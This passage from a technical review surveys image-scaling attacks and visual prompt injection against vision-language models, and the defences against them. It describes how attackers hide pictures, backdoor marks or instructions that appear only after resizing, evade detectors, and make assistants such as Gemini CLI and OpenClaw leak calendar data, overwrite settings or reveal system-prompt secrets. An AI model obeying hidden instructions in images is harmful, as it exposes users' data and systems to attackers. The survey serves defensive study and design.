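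Quiring and colleagues then attacked the safer methods with full knowledge of how they work. Against Pillow, they limited how many pixels the attack could alter freely, to try to keep the changes invisible. The attack failed on all 120 image pairs with bilinear scaling. With bicubic scaling, it succeeded on one pair, but the hidden picture was obvious.

The researchers' two attacks on area scaling could always turn the shrunken image into the target, but only by overwriting most of the original. The researchers measured the damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels for how closely two images match. They treated anything above 25 as a strong match and anything below 15 as a failed disguise, and the two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7. When they let the attacker pick the most suitable cover picture for each target, one attack averaged 16, slightly above the cut-off for failure.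 They still concluded that area scaling held up in this case, because the target was visible in every image they inspected.

Averaging pixels when shrinking an image weakens the altered pixels but still includes them. Quiring and colleagues found that what remained of them no longer produced the attacker's chosen label, but the model still sometimes returned a wrong one. That matters for a site that screens for weapons, because a slightly lower score may be enough to let a picture through.

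The second defence repairs suspect pixels before the image is shrunk. Given the scaling method and output size, the software can list exactly which pixels the resizer will read. It replaces each one with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any others on the list. In the row of twelve, the neighbours of every altered pixel are all 200, so the repair restores each of those pixels to 200. An attacker would have to change about half of the neighbours to move the median, and changing even 20% of them left clear traces in the picture.

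The median repair restored the original labels of 99.6% to 100% of attack images, depending on the library and method, while 98.9% to 99.6% of ordinary images kept theirs. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, had lower rates on both measures, roughly 88% to 98%. The repair depends on knowing the resizer, so a customer who cannot see a vision service's code would have to guess which one it uses.

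These tests all assume that the attacker wants to hide a complete second picture in the image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* describes, but sets aside, attacks that combine scaling with computed noise aimed at the model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) takes this combined approach, treating the resizer and the model as two targets in one system. An attacker needs much less control over the shrunken image to shift a model's output than to make a different picture appear. The results for area scaling and median repair therefore do not show how well either would work against the combined attack.

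### Detecting an altered image

Preventing an attack leaves no record that anyone attempted it. A company may want that record to find the person responsible or to clean a collection of training images. It may also use a closed system whose resizer it can't replace.

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, raised two further objections to prevention: a new resizer may not suit existing systems, and repairing pixels may degrade ordinary pictures. They proposed three checks that do not alter the image. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. If shrinking turned a picture of a sheep into one of a wolf, the enlarged copy will also show a wolf. The second applies a filter that replaces each pixel with the darkest in its neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and then makes the same comparison. The third looks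 for unusual peaks in the frequency spectrum.

A frequency spectrum describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine texture. A scaling attack alters pixels at regular intervals, which produces sharp peaks in the spectrum. Kim and colleagues counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum. They reported that the three checks combined were 99.8% to 99.9% accurate and took under 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

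In 2023 Quiring and colleagues retested the spectrum check and measured its accuracy at 50%, no better than chance. Ordinary photographs can also have peaks in their spectrum, for instance from the bars of a car's radiator grille. The researchers' improved version uses the output size, which the defender knows, to calculate where an attack's peaks must fall. It then measures either how strong the spectrum is at those places (peak spectrum) or how far the strongest nearby peak lies from the expected one (peak distance).

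They also built spatial checks, which work directly on the pixels. One applies the median repair and compares the repaired picture with the original. Another version compares the two patch by patch, to detect changes too small to show up when whole pictures are compared.

Half the images in each test set were attacks and half were ordinary photographs, and the researchers set every threshold to give a false-positive rate of about 1%. The small changes were black squares covering 225 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in the shrunken image. An attacker can use marks like these as a backdoor, so that a model trained on marked images learns to give the attacker's label whenever the mark appears. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and false-positive rates.

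| Check | Accuracy, whole picture replaced | Accuracy, small square added | Small squares caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81.0% | 63% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% | 81% |
| Median repair, whole picture | 99.8% | 50.2% | 1% |
| Shrink and enlarge | 98.5% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Median repair, by patches | 96.5% | 76.4% | 54% |

Quiring and colleagues report that frequency checks detect 90% of attacks with small squares and that spatial checks detect at least 75%. Those figures are actually accuracies, which also count the ordinary photographs that the checks correctly passed. A check that flags nothing would score 50% on the same set. The best frequency check caught about four in five attacks, and the best spatial check caught little more than half. Multicoloured squares were harder still to detect, and lowered the accuracy of the peak-spectrum check to 79%.

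Both frequency checks also remained about 99.7% accurate when the hidden picture was faint, appearing only as a 30% layer after shrinking. The accuracy of the whole-picture median comparison fell to 93.5%.

### Why the ranking reverses against an adaptive attacker

The peaks are a side effect of the attack, and an attacker can hide them and still carry out the attack. Quiring and colleagues weakened the spectrum at the places used by the peak-spectrum check. When the attack hid small squares, the check's accuracy dropped from 87% to 33%, while the backdoor worked as often as before, in about 77% of cases. The test set had two attacks for each ordinary image, so an accuracy of 33% probably means that the check missed nearly every attack. When the attack hid a whole picture, weakening the peaks also reduced the images' brightness and contrast, and the success rate fell from 100% to 73%.

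The attacker sacrificed less by adding false peaks to confuse the peak-distance check. A modest amount cut that check's accuracy on whole pictures to 62%, and 99% of the attacks still worked.

Spatial checks measure a difference that the attacker can't remove as easily. If the original shows a cat and the shrunken picture shows a dog, enlarging the shrunken picture still gives a dog, which doesn't match the original. The median repair is also harder to defeat because it relies on untouched neighbouring pixels, which the attack needs to stay invisible.

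However, the case for spatial checks rests partly on argument rather than measurement. The 2023 study relies on earlier adaptive tests of the median repair and ran no new attack on the patch-by-patch version, though it mentions that an attacker might spread a mark across several patches. Even when nobody tries to evade it, this supposedly robust check misses almost half of the ordinary attacks that make small changes. The study recommends running both kinds of check together. Flagging an image when either the peak-spectrum or the patch check raised an alarm caught 86% of the small squares, at a false-positive rate of 2%.

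### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

In August 2020 Konrad Rieck, a co-author of both studies, said that no real attacks were known, according to idw's *Computer Scientists at TU Braunschweig Develop Defence Against Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020). The main worry at the time was wrong labels. Attackers can now also use the technique against assistants that read pictures and can send email or open a calendar, because the picture that appears after shrinking can contain written instructions.

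The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. A user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Shrinking the picture revealed instructions that the user had never seen, and the assistant followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to another email address. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. Trail of Bits first had to work out each system's resizing method by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

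According to a summary of press coverage by AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but said the problem was not a vulnerability in the default configuration, since a user would first have to switch off safeguards. This is consistent with the demonstration, which used the default settings of Zapier, a service that connects the assistant to other programs. Those settings set Gemini CLI to approve every action without asking. Google's answer addresses what the assistant did after reading the text, but not why it should read text that its user cannot see.

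Trail of Bits recommend that a service limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid shrinking images, rather than search for the least vulnerable resizing method. If the service must transform an image, they recommend showing the user a preview of what the model will receive, including in command-line and programming tools. They think the strongest defence is to limit what text in an image can trigger, because those limits also cover instructions that arrive by other routes.

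Their first piece of advice goes further than the evidence on area scaling requires. Quiring and colleagues found a large and well-understood difference between scaling methods, and a service that has to shrink images would be unwise to ignore it. But the advice makes sense for a company that can't be sure which resizer each of its products uses.

As with flattening, the preview has to show the same copy of the image that goes to the model. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size upload, which would have falsely reassured users, and Gemini CLI displayed nothing. Generating a separate preview with the browser's own resizer would be little better, because it may read different pixels than the resizer that prepares the model's copy.

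Previews also help only if someone looks at them. They suit a person who attaches a photograph to a chat, but when an agent collects images from web pages by itself, nobody is there to check the preview. On a moderated website, the uploader may be the attacker, so the moderator should see the preview.

### Text that survives averaging

Two later studies tested attacks on vision-language models. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted images based on the answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their evidence is weak because they used only 20 images and one model, and their figures conflict. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, but the results give 87% and 91%. They also report about 12 model calls per trial, although the procedure averaged 23 rounds and needs an answer from the model in every round. They propose comparing an image at several sizes as a defence but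 did not test it.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested that idea on images that area scaling cannot make safe. They used an image generator to work lettering into busy textures such as woven cloth and foliage. The letters consist of broad light and dark regions, which fine detail obscures at full size. Averaging removes the detail and leaves the letters, so area scaling made almost no difference. The attack worked on 68 of 100 images without it and 67 with it. Median filtering, blurring and JPEG compression were no more effective.

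The danger depends heavily on the final size. Zhao and colleagues counted a success when a model failed to report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it after shrinking. Averaged over four commercial models, the rates were as follows:

| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.8% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.6% |

A service that gives its model at least 224 pixels a side is therefore much less vulnerable than one that uses tiny thumbnails. The study had no human participants, so it does not show that a person would miss the text at full size. In the same study, two web-browsing agents noticed the hidden text in 30% and 68% of trials, but took a harmful action in only about 4%.

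The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the model's reading of the 512-pixel image with its readings of nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text repeatedly appears in the small copies but not in the large one. On 70 attack images, it cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers retrained their generator on images that ScaleGuard had missed, it still cut the rate on a separate set of 40 from 42.5% to 15.0%. A stricter rule for deciding whether the model had recovered the text gave much lower rates on the first set, 15.7% without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. ScaleGuard therefore reduces the success rate, but by an uncertain amount.

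ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 comparable clean images, but with such a small sample the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%. It also needs ten readings per image, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long those take. A service that always shrinks images to one known size can check for hidden text with less computation, by running its text check on the exact image the model will receive and comparing the words with those found at full size.

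### The cost of safer resizing

Area scaling and median repair process far more pixels than nearest-neighbour scaling, and both were noticeably slower in the 2020 tests. But Quiring and colleagues found that their defences took not much more than a tenth of the time that VGG19, a standard image classifier, needed for one picture. The extra time could matter more on a phone, or in a system that handles live video with a very small model.

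The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. A model trained on images from one resizer is used to their sharpness, and area scaling may produce softer ones. Quiring and colleagues warn that uniform averaging can blur details needed to recognise an object, but in their main evaluation they don't report how many ordinary images change label as a result. PyTorch's warning about mismatched preprocessing also applies here. Before switching, a service should resize a few thousand of its own labelled images with both resizers and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. If accuracy falls, the service can retrain the model on area-scaled images, or keep the old resizer and apply the median repair before it.

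Shrinking in two stages may also limit the mismatch. The service first uses area scaling to shrink the image to exactly twice the model's input size, then halves it with the original bilinear resizer. At a factor of two, bilinear scaling weights every pixel equally, so it skips none. Customers of a rented service could do the first stage themselves if the supplier publishes the model's input size. This follows from the arithmetic, but a service would still need to test it on its own model.

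Limiting the size of uploads takes almost no computation but can turn away many honest users. A service whose classifier takes 224 by 224 pixels would have to reject nearly every photograph from a modern phone. The limit is more realistic for assistants whose models accept large images. Other services can accept the large file, shrink it once with area scaling, and keep only the smaller copy for the model, the moderators and the public page. Users then lose resolution, which may be acceptable in a chat application but probably not on a photography site.

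## Finding hidden text and deciding what to do with it

Careful decoding and resizing give the model the same picture people see, but that picture can still contain text that people overlook. Google's OCR could read most of the faint text that Borkar and Chen's hurried viewers missed, so a service can start by running OCR on every upload. Amplifying the contrast first and reading the image at several sizes make the check more thorough. The service then has to judge whether the text is harmful. If it seems to be, the service can block the image, mask the text, flag the image for human review, or pass it on with a warning that the text is untrusted.

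### Amplifying faint text

To amplify local contrast, the software takes a small window of the image and stretches the brightness values inside it to fill the whole range from 0 to 255:

p′ = 255 × (p − m) / (M − m)

Here p is a pixel's brightness, m and M are the lowest and highest values in the window, and p′ is the new brightness. If the letters have a brightness of 230 and the background 240, the difference is easy to miss on a screen. The formula multiplies that difference by about 25, which makes the letters black and the background white.

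The window has to be small. If it also includes a dark object with a brightness of 40, the range is 200 and the multiplier is about 1.3, so the difference between letters and background grows only from 10 levels to 13.

Camera noise causes the opposite problem. Sensors add small random errors to every pixel, and stretching the contrast 25 times turns errors of 2 levels into errors of about 50. The formula stretches an empty wall even further, because noise is the only variation there. If the wall's pixel values span 4 levels, the multiplier is 64, and the wall becomes black and white speckle in which OCR may find letters that don't exist. Capping the multiplier at about 25 reduces the speckle, but errors of about 50 levels remain.

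Amplification also can't make text clearer relative to the noise, because it multiplies both. In this example the text is five times as strong as the noise both before and after the stretch. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours before the stretch can improve the ratio. This cuts random noise to a third, so the noise after the stretch is about 17 levels instead of 50, while the middle of a stroke at least three pixels wide keeps its full contrast. If a stroke is only one pixel wide, its contrast also falls to a third, so averaging doesn't help with small thin letters.

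Screenshots and computer graphics have no camera noise, so a service can amplify them much more than photos, at least if they arrive as PNG files, because JPEG compression adds faint patterns. Amplification can't reveal text in exactly the background colour, but the model can't detect that text either.

All of this is arithmetic, and a service would have to test the settings on its own photographs with its own OCR software.

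### How faint can the text be?

Text that is too faint for people to see may also be too faint for the model to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off. Prompt injection means adding instructions to a model's input that its user never gave, and here the instructions were words in a photograph. The researchers gave the letters the average colour of the surrounding region, made them slightly brighter, and sent the pictures to GPT-4-turbo, an old OpenAI model.

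| Extra brightness of the letters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 levels | 18% |
| 15 levels | 52% |
| 20 levels | 64% |

The 18% in the first row is presumably due to texture. Few pixels on a pavement match the pavement's average colour exactly, so flat letters in that colour still show up as smooth shapes. Blending each letter into the background pixel by pixel preserves the texture, and the success rate with this method never rose above 10%.

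Text size also mattered. In a separate test with bright purple letters, the attack never worked in 800 attempts at the smallest size, but worked in 303 of 800 (38%) at the largest.

These results are encouraging for the defender because a difference of 20 levels needs a stretch of only about 13 times, which raises noise of 2 levels to about 25. But Nagaraja and colleagues report no test with human viewers, so nobody knows how many people would have missed the text. They also sent each picture without a question from a user, so the instruction in the picture had no competing request.

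Newer models differ widely. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on scanned documents. Each document was paired with a real user's question and had a line of text added at the top. The added text was meant to trigger a tool call, which is a request from the model to the surrounding software, such as to send a message or make a payment. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the intended tool with exactly the intended details.

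| Added text | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest contrast, default size | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Lowest contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 5% | 7% | 76% |

Making the text hard to see almost stopped the attack from working on GPT-5.5 and Claude, but made little difference on Gemini. If the pages were white, the faintest text in this test differed from the background by about 17 levels, which is within the range that Nagaraja and colleagues used. A service therefore can't count on faint text being harmless, and may need to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

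### Running OCR, and what it misses

OCR software tends to work best on letters within a certain range of heights. A service can enlarge the upload to find tiny text, and shrink it to find large, camouflaged lettering that appears only at a small size. One version should be the exact image the model will receive. Reading three sizes, each with and without amplified contrast, takes six OCR passes per upload, so a busy site might run the full set only on images that go to an assistant that can use tools.

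The main weakness of this check is that the model may be able to read text that the OCR software misses. DeepKeep, a security vendor, demonstrated this in July 2026 with an attack it calls InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes two versions, one with nearly invisible text and one with distorted text. Both got past OCR scanners, but the models could still read them. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, but a picture in the project's files led the model to add a login system with an administrator account for the attacker.

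DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the Russian news report *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), all four followed the instructions in both versions. Neither article gives success rates or names the OCR software, and DeepKeep sells defences, so it has a reason to choose striking examples. The gap between the OCR software and the models is still plausible, because OCR software looks for characters in fairly standard shapes, while a vision-language model can use context to work out a word from damaged letters.

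Some instructions contain no text. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, got models to carry out commands conveyed by rows of small pictures, as in a rebus puzzle. OCR software can't find words in such an image, no matter how many sizes the image is scanned at.

One partial remedy is to treat unreadable text as a warning sign. OCR software usually finds regions that look like text before it tries to read them. If it gets only nonsense from a region, the service can mask that region or send it to a stronger reader. This wouldn't help with text too faint for the software to locate.

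The stronger reader could be another vision-language model, or even the same one, told to copy out all the text in the image. But models do this less reliably than one might expect. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put unwanted instructions into documents, converted the documents to page images and gave them to several models. In one experiment with 90 documents, they asked three models to copy out the instruction, and separately measured how often each model obeyed it while answering an ordinary question about the document.

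| Model | What the instruction asked for | Copied it out | Obeyed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Add a code to the answer | 67% | 0% |
| | Put the answer in a set format | 72% | 2% |
| | Replace the answer | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-5-nano | Add a code to the answer | 52% | 0% |
| | Put the answer in a set format | 54% | 0% |
| | Replace the answer | 37% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Add a code to the answer | 91% | 38% |
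| | Put the answer in a set format | 98% | 58% |
| | Replace the answer | 96% | 0% |

GPT-5-nano would have missed about half of these instructions if used as a text filter, even though they were in ordinary print on a page. It had often read them anyway. When asked what a replacement instruction said to do, it identified both the operation and the exact wording 86% of the time, though it had copied out only 37% of the replacement instructions.

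A model that screens text for hidden instructions can also obey them. When Qwen received the documents as plain text and had to copy out the replacement instruction, it obeyed that instruction in 89 of 90 cases. Such a model should therefore have no access to tools or private data, and the software that receives its output should accept only a transcript or a score.

### Reading an instruction without obeying it

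Gemini copied out 96% of the replacement instructions in the table but obeyed none of them. So a model's ability to read an instruction in an image is a poor guide to whether it will obey that instruction, which affects what a service should do with the text that OCR finds.

Many systems paste the extracted text into the prompt to help the model read small print. Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen with pages that contained instructions to add a code or change the format. Qwen followed 1% of the instructions when it received the pages as images and 42% when it received them as OCR transcripts, even though the transcripts contained recognition errors. In both cases, the system prompt included an instruction to treat the document as untrusted.

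In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in a simpler test. They gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image, such as to write a sentence about a cat and to write one about a dog. Every model followed the text instruction more often, from twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. All six could follow the instruction in the image when it was the only one. The researchers attribute the preference to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mainly from text and to treat images as something to describe.

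A service that pastes OCR output into a prompt may therefore turn a weak attack into a strong one. The safest course is to send the extracted text only to the filter, not to the main model. If the main model needs a transcript, the service could render it as a clean image. Zhang and colleagues propose rendering all untrusted text this way. On user-supplied documents, the method cut the worst-case attack success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 100% to 18%, even though some of the attacks were designed to beat it.

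The protection does not work against instructions that were in an image from the start, and Liu and colleagues found that it weakened when the page had larger type or a higher resolution. An attacker who could try eight differently worded instructions did almost as well against Qwen with images as with text.

What the user says also affects whether a model follows instructions in an image. Liu and colleagues kept the page the same and changed only whether the user prohibited or permitted following the instruction on it. With permission, Gemini followed the instruction every time. That is the right behaviour when someone photographs a recipe or a form and asks for help following it, but an ordinary request can therefore remove much of the model's resistance.

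### Judging the text

The simplest way to judge extracted text is to look for forbidden words. *DIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on one family of vision-language models, found that OCR detected the harmful keyword in every image of its sample. But the keywords were words like "beat", "steal" and "gun", which also appear in many harmless pictures. The study concludes that a useful filter would need to consider the text together with the picture and the user's prompt.

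Looking for commands instead of keywords also works badly, because ordinary images often contain commands. Most road signs are commands. A receipt may include an instruction to keep it for returns, and a screenshot of a settings page has many buttons with labels such as "Delete" and "Allow". Memes are mostly text over a picture, and the text is often ironic. A screenshot of a news story about prompt injection may include an attack quoted word for word.

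Whether a person would notice the text is probably a better clue. The service can measure how much the letters differ in brightness from their background and how tall they would be on a typical screen. An instruction to an AI assistant in letters only 10 brightness levels from the background is hard to explain innocently. Faintness alone proves little, since receipts fade and photographers put pale watermarks on their pictures. Faint text that gives an instruction unrelated to the picture is much stronger evidence than either faintness or an unrelated instruction alone.

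Even this fails for text in plain view, which may be just as dangerous to an agent that acts on what it sees. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". The sign might direct a self-driving car around a roadblock, belong to a car park that the car is passing, or be an attacker's attempt to send the car off a cliff. The words are the same in each case, so no filter that examines only the text can tell these cases apart.

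One study tested six existing defences on agents that edit images or carry out physical tasks, and found that all six lost many useful warnings, such as a notice that a microwave is out of order. The study's own system separates the part that interprets the scene from the part that decides what to do, and checks whether a sign is reliable before acting on it. The study reports that this system kept more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. The main tests used only a few hundred cases, but they measured both how often the system lost helpful cues and how often it followed misleading ones, which most studies of such defences don't.

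### Blocking, masking and flagging

Blocking an image is reasonable when the evidence is strong and a wrong decision would do little harm, for example when a site that accepts only profile photographs finds a long, nearly invisible instruction in one. It is a poor response for an expenses program that reads receipts, because an employee with a faded receipt can't supply a better one.

Masking removes the suspicious text and keeps the rest of the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, built a masking filter called TaCo-Guard for smart glasses, whose wearers may ask a model whether the path ahead is safe or which way the exit is. The filter works in four steps:

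1. EasyOCR, a free OCR program, finds the text in the scene.
2. A small language model gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
3. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
4. The vision-language model receives the blurred image.

The researchers printed misleading instructions, placed them in real rooms and photographed them through Meta's smart glasses. They tested twelve models on six tasks. Averaged over all models and tasks, the published attack success rates fall from 27% without the filter to 3% with it. The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, followed every instruction in three of the tasks without the filter and between 12% and 15% of them with it.

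The rates are nearly all multiples of 1/26, so each task probably had about 26 photographs. A result of 15% would then mean four successful attacks, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 34%. Li and colleagues say the filter has little effect on normal use because it blurs only some of the text, but they give no figures to support this. They acknowledge that most of their printed instructions were explicit and easy to notice. The filter relies entirely on OCR, so text that OCR misses reaches the model unchanged.

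The filter scores each piece of text separately, so each part of an instruction split across several places might get a low score. Scoring all the text together as well should help. A solid patch would be safer than a blur, which can leave large letters readable. The patch should cover the whole text region, since a patch in the shape of the letters would still spell the words.

Flagging an image for a moderator lets a person decide doubtful cases. The moderator should see the amplified version beside the original, with a box around the text, because they may otherwise overlook the faint letters, as other viewers do.

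### Warning the model

The remaining option is to pass the image to the model with a warning not to trust the text in it. Chen and colleagues compared several such warnings against OCR filters and simple image processing, using the 100 document images per model from their main attack.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning that text in images is data, not commands | 36% | 11% | 14% |
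| Warning to use a tool only if the user asks for it | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with suspected attacks removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Complete OCR text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence works well for all three models. Halving the resolution was the best choice for GPT-5.5 and among the worst for the other two. The warning about tools did almost nothing for GPT-5.5 but prevented most of the attacks on Claude and Gemini.

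Removing suspected attacks from the OCR text was a surprisingly weak defense, probably because the model still received the original image with the instruction in it. A service that removes text from the OCR output should also mask it in the image.

Supplying the complete OCR text, attack included, also gave some of the lowest rates, which is surprising because Qwen became much more obedient when it received transcripts. The two experiments used different models and attacks. The two warnings surrounding the suspicious words may also have helped the model connect those words with the line in the image. But Liu and colleagues also marked the boundaries of their documents, and Qwen still obeyed 42% of the time. A service should test this method on its own model before using it.

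The real protection is probably weaker than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues developed each image against an undefended model and state that they ran no adaptive attacks on the defences. In their other results, ready-made attack texts worked on 6% of images against both GPT-5.5 and Claude, but the rate rose to 47% after up to 1,600 attempts per image, with another model rewriting the text each time. An attacker who put as much effort into attacking a defended model might well undo much of the improvement.

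The table also doesn't show what drawbacks the defences have for ordinary users. Strong compression and lower resolution make small print harder to read, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the users' questions the models still answered correctly. The OCR methods would presumably do worse against faint or distorted text, since the added text was in plain view.

### Limiting what text in an image can trigger

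The application can withhold a tool instead of warning the model not to use it. If a user uploads a receipt and asks for the total, the model doesn't need to be able to send email while it answers. Without email access, an instruction on the receipt to forward the user's messages fails, even if OCR missed it and the model tries to follow it. Withholding tools also works against distorted text and picture puzzles, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

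Trail of Bits recommended limits of this kind after their demonstration with Google's calendar. Once the model opens an untrusted image, the application can treat everything the model does afterward as potentially influenced by that image. It can still let the model answer questions and look up public information, but it should ask the user before the model sends data elsewhere, spends money, deletes files or changes permissions. The application has to write the confirmation message itself and show the actual recipient or amount, because a summary from the model might be part of the attack.

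An attack on OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can run on their own computers, shows where such a limit would have helped. Chen and colleagues connected the assistant to a public channel on Discord, a chat service, where any stranger could send it text and pictures. In a simulation of this set-up, GPT-5.5 overwrote one of the assistant's settings files in none of 100 cases when the attack used text alone, but in 90 when it used text and a picture together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number rose from 32 to 100. The changed settings could authorise further commands the next time the assistant started, and the researchers used this to run a harmful program on a real installation.

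The system prompt already contained strong warnings against following instructions from outsiders. A fixed rule that nothing from a public channel can change the settings files would have blocked this route, regardless of the model's output.

Such rules are harder to apply when the user's task requires the same abilities the attacker wants to use. The developer in DeepKeep's test had asked for changes to a website, so the application couldn't forbid the model to write code, but it could have required approval for any new administrator account. Antipov recommends access limits, logs and confirmation for high-risk actions, which would all apply here. Zhang and colleagues note that controls outside the model can give stronger, sometimes provable, guarantees than warnings, but take a lot of work to build and integrate. If the application asks for approval too often, users may also start to approve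 requests without reading them.

Access to private data needs a separate limit. In another test, Chen and colleagues put invented personal details into the system prompt, told the models not to reveal them, and then tried to extract them using text in an image. This worked in at least 90% of cases on each of the three commercial models. The attack required no tool because the models included the details in their answers. The dependable protection is to keep private information out of the prompt unless the task needs it, particularly when someone other than its owner will see the answer.

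Limits on actions can't help when the answer itself is harmful. If a printed notice causes smart glasses to tell a blind wearer that there are no stairs ahead, the application has no tool call to block. It could at least require the model to cite the source of its information. Li and colleagues did not count a navigation attack as successful if the model attributed its answer to the planted text, and a wearer who hears "a notice says the path is flat" has a reason to check.

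## Making the model less easily swayed by text in the picture

A shop that sorts product photographs can't block or mask every word, because most packaging has words on it. Where text has to stay legible, the service can try to make the model rely on it less. Most work on this concerns CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that scores how well a caption matches an image. Developers use CLIP and similar models as classifiers and as the image-processing part of larger models that answer questions.

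### Why CLIP may label an apple by the word stuck on it

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images and captions from the web, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the software encodes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of an apple", and compares each caption's vector with the image's. It then converts the similarities into probabilities:

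p_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_i is the similarity between the image and caption i, with a maximum of 1, and τ is a constant of about 0.01. Because τ is small, slight differences in similarity change the probabilities a lot. If "apple" scores 0.27 and "pear" 0.25, and these are the only labels, the probability of "apple" is 88%. If a sticky note reading "pear" raises the score for "pear" to 0.29, the answer becomes "pear", also at 88%.

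This training doesn't separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a book cover, so an encoder that picks up written words presumably matches more captions. The vector for an apple with a note on it then reflects both the fruit and the word.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated what this could do to a household robot. They placed stickers bearing the name of the object the robot had to fetch, and the attack worked in 67.8% of 59 trials. In some trials, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The wrong label also stayed in the robot's map of the room after the sticker was out of view. But they had added CLIP to the software for the experiment, because the robot's original detector does not respond to text.

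### How exposed are current models?

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measures the problem with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. It also includes a version of the photographs with the word covered up and another with the word typed in digitally. The model has to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

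Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the typed words by 36. (Iranmanesh and Liu give the first figure as 26% in one place, but the original gives it in percentage points.) Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score below that means the model chooses the word on the note more often than the correct answer.

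| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, use the OpenAI encoder in the first row. The larger language model in LLaVA 34B apparently makes up for much of the encoder's weakness. Replacing the encoder with a more robust one is less promising, because in a preliminary experiment this did not clearly make the model more robust and made it worse overall.

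An operator may gain as much from choosing a different model as from adding a defence. Among models with the same architecture but different training data, accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68% to 92%, although some of the less easily swayed models may just be worse at reading. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) also found large differences between models and concluded that no single defence suits them all.

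High scores on SCAM can be falsely reassuring. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini was 99% accurate on SCAM's photographs but only 55% accurate on another set, for which a vision-language model had chosen the misleading text. GPT-4.1-mini might have got some of the second set's questions wrong even without that text, but SCAM's unrelated words on sticky notes are clearly an easy test for such a model.

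### A learned prefix for class names

An early defence changes the captions without changing the model. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, put an artificial word before each class name, so that a caption becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". The artificial word is a vector with no spelling, and training changes only that vector.

Training rewards prefixed captions that lead to the right class on images with a wrong label written across them. It also penalises, with three times the weight, any difference between the probabilities with and without the prefix on clean images. The aim is for a picture containing the written word "mouse" to still match "a photo of a mouse" but no longer match "a photo of a [DP] mouse".

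| Test images | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
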